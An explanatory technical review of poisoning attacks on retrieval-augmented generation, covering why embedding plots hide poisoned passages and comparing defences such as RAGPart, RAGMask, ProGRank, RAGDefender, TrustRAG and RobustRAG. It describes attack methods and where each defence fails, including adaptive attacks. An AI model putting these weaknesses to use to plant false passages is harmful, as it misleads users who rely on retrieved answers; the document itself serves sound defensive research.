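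Adding a single point can distort a picture more severely. Bergam and colleagues placed 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. When they added one point at the centroid of the data, the clusters disappeared from the picture. In so many dimensions, points in a cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the middle, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took up much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours. The PCA picture hardly changed. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

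Bergam and colleagues call this a "poison point". They weren't studying retrieval, but corpus poisoning is closely similar, because a passage aimed at many queries also sits in the middle of a group and becomes a neighbour of its members. They also tested 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, using embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points, about 10% of the collection, could halve the articles' silhouette in the t-SNE picture. This isn't evidence that a t-SNE plot would reveal a poisoned passage, because they inserted vectors rather than texts, and an attacker needs far less than 10%.

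### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued extensively about these pictures. In plots of single-cell data, each dot is a cell, and its thousands of original coordinates measure how active its genes are. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that two-dimensional plots are counterproductive for exploring such data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest neighbours in the picture, using the Jaccard distance. This is 1 minus the fraction of cells in either list that appear in both. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP. At a distance of 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells.

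Chari and Pachter also found groups of equidistant points, like the corners of the tetrahedron, in real data. One dataset had over 2.5 million such groups, each with three to eight cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, yet UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They claim that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their original values would require at least 1,842 dimensions. That number comes from a standard formula, 8 log(10,000) / 0.2², which gives enough dimensions for any dataset of that size. A particular dataset may need far fewer. Embeddings of 768 numbers, for example, fit exactly into 768 dimensions.

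In the best-known part of the paper, Chari and Pachter plotted data in the shape of an elephant, using a program they wrote to force data into any chosen outline. On two measures of quality, the elephant plot scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures only test how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to do. They added other measures, including these two, based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours:

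| | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the picture are of the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| True neighbours are also neighbours in the picture | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

A dot's neighbours in a t-SNE or UMAP picture are therefore usually of the same type as the dot, but are not its nearest neighbours in the original data. The cell types came from clustering, which might favour methods that display clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known types. They reached the same conclusion.

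Both sides accept that the plots distort distances, and neither recommends using them for quantitative analysis. They disagree about whether a distorted picture is still a good source of ideas. Lause and colleagues think it is, provided the researcher tests each idea on the full data. De Bodt and colleagues take the same position in their review. Its authors include Dmitry Kobak, who also co-wrote Lause's reply, and Leland McInnes, who co-invented UMAP.

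In the reply, the cell types had a much higher silhouette in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the full data. Lause and colleagues take this to mean that distances in the full space are a poor guide to cell type. But Bergam and colleagues' proof allows that the method could have turned weak clusters into strong ones. The high same-type rate shows that the groups are real, but the white space between them doesn't measure how different they are.

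If the 90% and 15% to 40% figures for cells are similar for text, a plot is a good guide to a passage's topic for someone inspecting a corpus. It is a poor guide to which passages a search would return, which is what poisoning depends on.

### Misuse in practice

Warnings about these plots have had little effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on systems for exploring data visually, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and many used t-SNE or UMAP to compare cluster densities or distances between clusters, which the methods don't preserve. Misuse continued at a similar level after Wattenberg and colleagues published their guide.

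Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use such plots. Three said they chose UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. About half the papers that used PCA applied it to an unsuitable task, such as finding clusters. The 2025 review *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, so misuse of PCA matters more in those fields.

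Outliers are an obvious thing to look for in a suspect corpus, but experts disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding them. Jeon and colleagues rate both t-SNE and UMAP as suitable, mainly because people in an earlier user study did best with these methods. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool. They prove that, however extreme an outlier is, t-SNE can't draw it further from the other points than about 3.3 times the width of that group, and in practice the distance was rarely more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

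Both t-SNE and UMAP can hide outliers. In t-SNE, the probabilities p(j|i) that link passage i to the other passages add up to 1 however isolated i is, so the method always pulls an outlier towards other passages. In UMAP, a passage's link to its nearest neighbour has weight 1 at any distance. An outlier on either kind of plot may be worth checking, but a plot without outliers is only weak evidence that the data has none.

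The next table lists what a reader can infer from each kind of picture.

| In the picture | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots close together | Possibly far apart in other directions | Probably the same topic, but often not nearest neighbours |
| Two dots far apart | At least that far apart | Possibly close |
| A large or small cluster | A lower limit on its spread | Almost nothing about its spread |
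| A wide gap between clusters | A real gap | Probably different groups, by an unknown amount |
| No visible clusters | Possibly clusters in other directions | Possibly clusters that another setting would show |

### Tools for looking at a corpus

The TensorFlow Embedding Projector, a Google tool that runs in a browser, draws PCA, t-SNE and UMAP pictures from a file of vectors. Clicking on a dot lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, by cosine or straight-line distance. This makes it convenient for checking a suspicious dot, but it works better on a sample of a few thousand passages than on a whole corpus.

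Apple has released an open-source tool for larger collections. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) reports that the tool can draw millions of points in real time and shows charts of the metadata next to the picture. An operator could use these charts to look at passages from one source or one week. The demonstration uses 196,630 wine reviews.

*WizMap* (2023) describes another open-source tool, which works like an online road map. It summarises each region of the picture in words, adding detail as the user zooms in. It can handle millions of points in the browser without a separate server, so confidential documents don't have to leave the operator's computer.

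Nomic Atlas is a hosted service that maps a collection of texts and labels its topics. Its maker also publishes DeepScatter, a browser viewer that loads points as needed. RAGxplorer, made specifically for RAG, plots a document's chunks alongside a question and marks the chunks that the search retrieved.

None of these features shows which parts of a picture are wrong. A package called distortions identifies some of them. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, it flags neighbouring points that the picture has separated and distant points that it has put together. The paper's examples come from biology, but the same two errors matter when a dot appears next to a query.

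### Inspecting a suspect corpus

Plotting a corpus of millions of passages would bury a few poisoned ones under other dots. A more useful picture starts from the queries:

1. Take a sample of real queries from the system's logs, for example 200, and retrieve the top 100 passages for each. This gives at most 20,000 passages.
2. Use the vectors already in the search index, and embed the queries exactly as the search system does.
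3. Project the queries and passages together. Standard t-SNE has no formula for adding new points to a finished picture.
4. Colour the passages by source, then by the date they entered the corpus. Draw the smallest groups last, so that larger ones don't hide them.
5. Look for passages among the queries, and for groups with the same recent date or unfamiliar source.
6. Repeat with other settings and at least one other method.
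7. Check every suspicious passage in the full space.

The lists have to be long because poisoned passages can rank below the top ten, as they often did in GASLITE's topic tests. But even long lists may miss the poisoned passages, and so leave them out of the picture, if the sample has no queries on the attacker's subject.

Colouring the points by metadata is probably the most useful step, because it adds information that the embeddings lack. De Bodt and colleagues recommend it, and mention that some of them used it to find clusters of retracted papers in a map of scientific abstracts. In a corpus, a tight group of passages that all arrived from one new source on the same day is worth checking, although it may be a legitimate bulk import.

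Finding a passage among queries is a weaker sign of poisoning. Some models put queries and passages in partly separate regions, and a passage that opens with a copied question may land in the query region. An ordinary FAQ page may land there too. In models that mix queries and passages, every good answer should lie among the queries.

The museum example shows why the last step is necessary. The question was at (0.8, 0.6, 0). The table adds a passage about a burglary at the museum and shows each point in two dimensions by leaving out the third coordinate.

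| Passage | Vector | Distance from the question in the picture | Cosine in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening hours | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Visitor's guide | (1, 0, 0) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Burglary | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| False claim about Sundays | (0.784, 0.588, 0.199) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The picture wrongly shows the burglary as closer to the question than the opening hours are. It also shows the burglary as three times as close as the visitor's guide, although both have the same cosine with the question. The cosines give the order in which the search would return the passages. The operator should compare a suspect passage's score with those of other passages for the same query.

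If a passage appears in the top-ten neighbour lists for 60 of the 200 queries, and those queries are about unrelated subjects, it is either a natural hub or was written to match many queries at once. Reading it will often show which, since optimised text is mostly gibberish. Counting appearances doesn't work for a passage aimed at a single question, because appearing for one query is normal.

A single poisoned passage of that kind will usually look ordinary in the picture as well. The false claim about Sundays is about the museum, so its dot belongs in the museum cluster and is close to the question for the same reason a correct answer's would be. Several poisoned passages for the same question are easier to notice, but they may not form a separate cluster. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE uses about 30 neighbours for each passage, so most of the neighbours of a passage in a group of five must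 be genuine passages on the same topic.

The choice of distance can also hide a poisoned passage. The poisoned passages that Li and colleagues made for Contriever had unusually long vectors, but a t-SNE or UMAP picture based on cosine similarity does not show length. An operator whose system ranks by dot product can add this information by colouring each dot according to its vector's length.

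## Can poisoned passages be detected or made harmless?

A false passage about the museum can look ordinary in a plot of the embedding space and have an ordinary similarity score, so detecting it requires other signs of the attack. Researchers have looked for unnatural wording, similarity scores that depend on a few words, and groups of passages that repeat the same claim. Other defences let the passage through and try to limit its effect on the answer.

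### Before a passage enters the index

The most direct defence is to limit who can add text. If only three editors can write to a company's help pages, an outsider has to get past one of them to plant a poisoned passage. But a system that searches email, forums or the open web would lose much of its purpose if it restricted its corpus this way.

An operator who can't restrict who edits the source documents can wait before indexing new edits. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors undo most bad edits within a day, so a search system that indexes only edits that have survived that long would avoid most of them. But its index would always be a day out of date, and it would still include false claims that no editor noticed.

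Software can also check the text itself. Many attacks add words that no person would write in that order, so an obvious check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. (This is related to the perplexity setting in t-SNE but applies to words.) For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects any text above a chosen limit.

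Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity with GPT-2 for documents from Natural Questions, before and after several attacks:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Clean documents | 143 |
| With HotFlip words for ANCE | 5,726 |
| With HotFlip words for Contriever | 989 |
| With HotFlip words for GTE Large | 224 |
| With HotFlip words for multilingual E5 | 113 |
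| With a copy of the question | 119 |
| Rewritten by a trained language model | 74 |

A filter would easily catch the HotFlip text for ANCE, but the last three kinds of text are less surprising than clean documents. The low figure for E5 may partly reflect a weak attack, since this HotFlip run got a document retrieved for only 18% of queries on that model. The rewritten documents are a more serious problem. They come from AdvRAGgen, an attack for which the same researchers trained a language model to reword an irrelevant document so that it ranks high for a question without copying the question. On Natural Questions, the four retrievers returned these documents for 70% to 91% of queries.

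Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of clean and poisoned passages overlap considerably. A strict perplexity limit would probably reject genuine text too, such as tables and lists of part numbers.

Rewording every document before indexing it has the same weakness. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, it disrupted the HotFlip text but did little against copied questions or AdvRAGgen, whose effect doesn't depend on an exact string of tokens. Rewording a corpus of millions of documents would also be expensive.

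A norm filter rejects passages with unusually long vectors. This could be very effective for Contriever, where the 2023 attack depended on long vectors, but it would do little for Dragon+ and nothing for a model that gives every vector length 1.

### Changing how the search scores a passage

Pathmanathan and colleagues' own defences act during retrieval. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors within every possible combination of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten vectors, one for each combination. The system runs one search for each combination and returns the documents that appear in the most result lists.

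Suppose someone hides the question about the museum's Sunday opening in an advertisement for watches. The fragment with the question has a dot product of 0.9 with the user's query, and the other four have 0.1 each. Six of the ten combinations of three fragments include the hidden question and score (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. The other four score 0.1. A genuine page whose fragments all score 0.5 beats the advertisement in all ten searches.

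Averaging fragments works better than joining their text before embedding, because the hidden question can't affect the vectors of other fragments. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, nine combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues show that a majority vote excludes the document in this case if one poisoned fragment is never enough to get a combination retrieved, which they assume but don't prove. With three poisoned fragments, seven combinations contain at least two, so the guarantee no longer applies.

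RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few tokens at a time in each, and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again without those tokens.

The researchers tested both defences on 512 queries. For each query, they tried to make three irrelevant documents retrievable. The table shows results for Natural Questions. The first group of figures is the share of queries for which the system found a relevant document without an attack. The second is the share for which it retrieved an irrelevant document containing a copied question.

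| Retriever | Relevant document found: no defence / RAGPart / RAGMask | Poisoned document retrieved: no defence / RAGPart / RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% / 54% / 69% | 78% / 3% / 4% |
| ANCE | 55% / 18% / 35% | 68% / 0% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% / 76% / 80% | 73% / 0% / 9% |
| GTE Large | 69% / 49% / 59% | 63% / 2% / 4% |

Both defences stopped nearly all of these attacks, and they did about as well against HotFlip as against AdvRAGgen. But the paper's claim that they preserve normal retrieval is hard to accept. With RAGPart, ANCE lost two-thirds of its successful searches, and even E5, the best retriever, lost about a fifth.

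This is probably because a genuine document can share the traits that these methods target in a poisoned one. If a long page answers the question in only one of its five fragments, RAGPart dilutes the answer just as it dilutes a hidden question. RAGMask may delete the words that make a good answer relevant, because hiding them also lowers the similarity.

An operator can make RAGMask gentler by raising δ. The next table shows the effect on a collection of finance texts attacked with AdvRAGgen.

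| Threshold δ | Relevant document found | Poisoned document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

The first two thresholds offer a reasonable choice between safety and search quality. The last row is puzzling, because at δ = 0.5 the program should delete hardly anything, yet the attack rate fell by 38 percentage points. The main results for RAGMask list a mask length of 1 token for normal searches and 10 for attacks. Unless this is a typo, the first table's figures for search quality and attack rate come from different settings.

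The more important limitation, which Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their defences look for text that makes an irrelevant document retrievable, and a false statement that directly answers the question needs no such text. Their example is a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, false claims without a copied question still changed the answers to 69% of Natural Questions queries, so a defence that neutralised only the copied question would not stop that attack.

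### Scores that change too easily

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) also tests whether a passage's score depends on a few words, but without rewriting the passage. It disturbs each passage slightly about 20 times, for instance by hiding random tokens, and each time computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to a small set of the retriever's weights. If a high score depends on a few optimised tokens, the gradient should change sharply whenever one of them is missing.

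One measure of this is consistency. If g₁, …, g_R are the gradients from R runs, it is

|average of gᵣ| / √(average of |gᵣ|²)

Two runs that both have the gradient (1, 0) have a consistency of 1, while runs with the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a consistency of 0.71. The second measure is how far the gradients of individual runs deviate from the average gradient. ProGRank turns both measures into penalties, multiplies them by a weight that is higher for passages with high scores, and subtracts the results from the cosine similarity.

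The published settings make the penalties large. If every run deviates from the average by 10%, the second penalty is 0.54, and if every run deviates by 20%, it is 1.37. The weight will usually be around 0.5, so a passage with 20% deviations loses about 0.4 more than one with 10% deviations. That is about four times the average gap between the passages ranked 1st and 100th in the *FormBench* test of OpenAI's model, so stability can matter much more than relevance to which passages rank highest.

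The retrieval results are consistent with this. Each query had only 50 clean passages plus the poisoned ones. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, all 50 clean passages ranked above every poisoned one for about 70% of queries, even though some of the 50 were presumably much less relevant than the poisoned passages.

Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences. GRADA, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, links the retrieved passages in a graph and favours those that resemble many others. It relies on poisoned passages being closer to the question than to genuine passages. GMTP finds the words that contribute most to a passage's score and checks whether a language model gives them a high probability. RAGuard tests the effect of leaving out one passage at a time.

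In the table, the first figure in each cell is the answer success rate, as judged by a language model, and the second is the share of correct answers. Both are averages over three attacks: PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, which, like Joint-GCG, optimises its text for both the retriever and the language model.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
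| None | 91% / 1% | 76% / 17% | 89% / 8% | – |
| GRADA | 8% / 29% | 6% / 57% | 3% / 43% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2% / 17% | 9% / 28% | 7% / 22% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 38% / 35% | 31% / 41% | 39% / 45% | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0% / 39% | 0% / 38% | 0% / 45% | 4.7 |

ProGRank stopped the attacks most reliably, but on Natural Questions GRADA produced far more correct answers in a fifth of the time. GMTP blocked most false answers, but users still got the right answer less than 30% of the time. Judging a defence only by how often it blocks false answers can therefore overstate its usefulness.

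Without an attack, ProGRank lowered answer quality on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.30, measured by an F1 score based on shared words. It also lowered quality slightly on MS MARCO but raised it on Natural Questions. All of these results come from small pools of passages, with 100 queries per dataset. The paper also has at least one arithmetic error. For a stricter measure of attack success on MS MARCO, it lists rates of 0%, 1.1% and 0% but gives their average as 3.3%.

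### Looking for a cluster of false passages

Another group of defences compares the retrieved passages with one another. PoisonedRAG's five passages per question all support the same false answer, so they tend to be very similar. On MS MARCO, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between the others.

Their defence, RAGDefender, uses this difference to guess which passages are false. For a question that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

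1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters.
2. It picks the five words with the highest weights in these passages and counts how many passages contain more than half of them.
3. If most passages do, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number of poisoned passages, n. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
4. It finds the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages (at least one pair) and gives each passage the sum of the squared cosines of its pairs.
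5. It removes the n passages with the highest sums.

Suppose passages A, B and C falsely say that the museum is closed on Sundays, and D correctly says that it is open. The cosines are 0.9 among A, B and C and 0.4 between any of them and D, so A, B and C form one cluster and D forms the other. If A, B and C share most of the important words, n is 3. The most similar pairs are AB, AC and BC, so A, B and C each get a score of 2 × 0.9², or 1.62, and D gets 0. RAGDefender removes A, B and C, and the language model receives only D.

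Now suppose that A, B and C are true and D is false. The calculation is the same because no step checks which claim is correct. RAGDefender therefore removes all three true passages and keeps the false one.

Kim and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. For Natural Questions, they gave each query one passage with the answer and four that were only loosely related, so there was no group of genuine passages that agreed. In this setup, RAGDefender kept the passage with the answer 97% of the time when there was no attack. They reported in their presentation slides that RAGDefender lowered accuracy by no more than 2% without an attack.

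Many real searches probably return only one or two passages that support the answer, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in their CorruptRAG paper. But popular questions can have many correct sources, which offer good protection against a single false passage, and RAGDefender could remove that protection. It also always forms two clusters, so it discards at least one passage even when nobody has attacked the system.

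The method works very well when poisoned passages outnumber clean ones. With four poisoned passages for each clean one on Natural Questions, it reduced answer success with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. It takes less than a second and doesn't need a graphics card or further calls to a language model. It was less effective in some other RAG designs. In BlendedRAG, with six poisoned passages for each clean one, answer success on MS MARCO fell only from 87% to 78%. Kim and colleagues also report that the method performs inconsistently when the system retrieves more than ten passages.

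### When there is only one false passage

TrustRAG's first stage also uses k-means to divide the retrieved passages into two clusters, and removes a cluster if it is suspiciously tight. It checks how many words the passages in the cluster share, to avoid discarding a genuine passage just because it was grouped with a poisoned one.

Zhou and colleagues tested this stage alone and with a second stage. The table shows answer success for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest poison rate corresponds to one inserted passage.

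| Poison rate | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering alone stopped nearly all attacks at a poison rate of 40%, but only about a third of those that used a single poisoned passage. This is expected, since one passage can't form a cluster. The weakness is serious because attacks such as CorruptRAG need only one passage.

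The second stage makes up for this by using what the language model learned in training. The model first answers the question without the retrieved passages, then compares its answer with them, discards what conflicts or seems irrelevant, and chooses which source to rely on. These extra steps make TrustRAG take about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

ASTUTE RAG, an earlier method that also uses the model's memory but doesn't cluster passages, allowed 11% of the single-passage attacks to succeed in the same test. Most of TrustRAG's protection against a single false passage therefore seems to come from the model's memory. Clustering matters more when there are several false passages. At a poison rate of 100%, ASTUTE RAG allowed 29% of attacks to succeed and TrustRAG allowed 2%.

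Relying on memory works well in these tests because the questions are about public facts. Without any retrieval, Llama answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, almost the same as the 71% it achieved with ordinary RAG. On HotpotQA, it knew only 38% of the answers, and a single poisoned passage still succeeded 18% of the time with both stages in place. (The other two models tested don't show such a clear pattern.)

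People use RAG mainly to answer questions about a company's internal files or last week's events, and a model has no useful memory of either. If the museum changed its opening hours last month, the model's memory might lead it to reject the correct passage. An attacker could also exploit the fact that a model's memory can be out of date by describing the true answer as outdated, as CorruptRAG does.

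*SeCon-RAG (2025)* applies a similar filter before retrieval. It groups the corpus's documents with k-means and excludes those that cluster too tightly around a centroid. In an ordinary corpus, the excluded documents might include successive versions of a contract or a product page copied for several countries.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the effect of false passages without trying to identify them. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, without access to the others, and the system then combines the answers, so a false passage can affect only one of the answers being combined, however persuasive it is.

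The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose the correct answer has a votes before the attack and the most common wrong answer has b. An attacker who gets m passages into the top k can displace at most m correct votes and add at most m wrong ones. The correct answer is therefore certain to win if

a − m > b + m, or a − b > 2m

RobustRAG combines keywords or word probabilities instead of counting whole answers, but it gives the same kind of certificate. It guarantees a minimum quality of answer for a particular question and a stated number of poisoned passages, whatever those passages contain. An attacker can void the guarantee by exceeding that number.

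The guarantee requires several genuine passages that each contain the answer. If three of five passages vote for the correct answer and none vote for a wrong one, a plain vote is safe against one poisoned passage, because replacing a correct vote with a wrong one still leaves a majority of 2 to 1. With only two correct votes, the same replacement could produce a tie. Most queries in the CorruptRAG paper's sample had fewer than three supporting passages, so for those queries a plain vote could not guarantee the correct answer against even one false passage.

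Questions that combine facts from two passages are also a problem for RobustRAG, because neither passage is enough by itself. When Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG without an attack, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions. It needed 11 calls to the language model per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG.

With Llama on Natural Questions, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of a single poisoned passage from 73% to 27%, but at a poison rate of 100%, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. RobustRAG relies on a vote, so it fails when false passages outnumber true ones, whereas RAGDefender removes the largest group of similar passages and so fails when most passages are true.

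*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)* describes ReliabilityRAG, another method that depends on true passages outnumbering false ones. It uses a model trained to recognise contradictions and looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. If the museum is open, but three passages say it is closed and only two say it is open, the three false passages form the largest consistent set.

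### Checking the answer afterwards

A system can also look for signs of poisoning while the language model generates an answer. RevPRAG, a method from 2025, examines the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text), which may differ when the model relies on a poisoned passage. This requires access to the activations, which customers of a commercial API generally don't have.

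False alarms could limit any detector of this kind, because most answers in a real system are presumably clean. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of poisoned answers but flags 1% of clean ones. In a million answers, it would catch 99 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. An operator could use the flags to trigger a second check, but could hardly block every flagged answer.

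Once someone reports a wrong answer, the operator can try to trace it to its source. A traceback method published in 2025 finds the poisoned texts this way so that they can be removed from the corpus. If the system recorded the passages it retrieved for each answer, the search can start with a handful of texts instead of millions. Tracing can protect later users, though it comes too late for the person who received the first wrong answer.

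One test is to remove one retrieved passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. This works if a single false passage is responsible. If three passages contain the same false claim, removing any one of them leaves two, so the answer may stay the same, making all three look harmless. This may be one reason why RAGuard, which leaves out passages in this way, still allowed 31% to 39% of attacks to succeed in Yin and colleagues' comparison. Removing groups of passages would solve the problem, but ten passages have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the number of tests grows quickly.

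### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence did. An attacker who knows how a defence works can rewrite or optimise passages to avoid the feature it looks for. Several of the researchers tested this on their own methods:

| Defence | Answer success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| TrustRAG, both stages | 1% to 9% |
| RAGDefender | 8% to 18% |
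| ProGRank | 2% to 3% |

These rates are low, but they don't show that the defences are secure. The people who designed a defence also designed the attack on it, and they had little reason to spend months making the attack work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open problem. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that attackers would find it difficult to adapt to RAGPart, but they report no attack designed to get past it.

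When HotFlip, an existing attack, ran for 100 rounds instead of 30, its success rate on multilingual E5 without a defence rose from 16% to 90%, while RAGPart and RAGMask kept it to 6% or less throughout. This is good evidence that the defences work against an attacker with more computing time, but that attacker was still optimising for the undefended retriever.

Nie and colleagues designed CRCP to survive the chunking and reranking that stopped most older attacks. If their results hold up, they suggest how much such adaptation can matter. Yin and colleagues also cite the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues as evidence that adaptive poisoning can weaken many defences.
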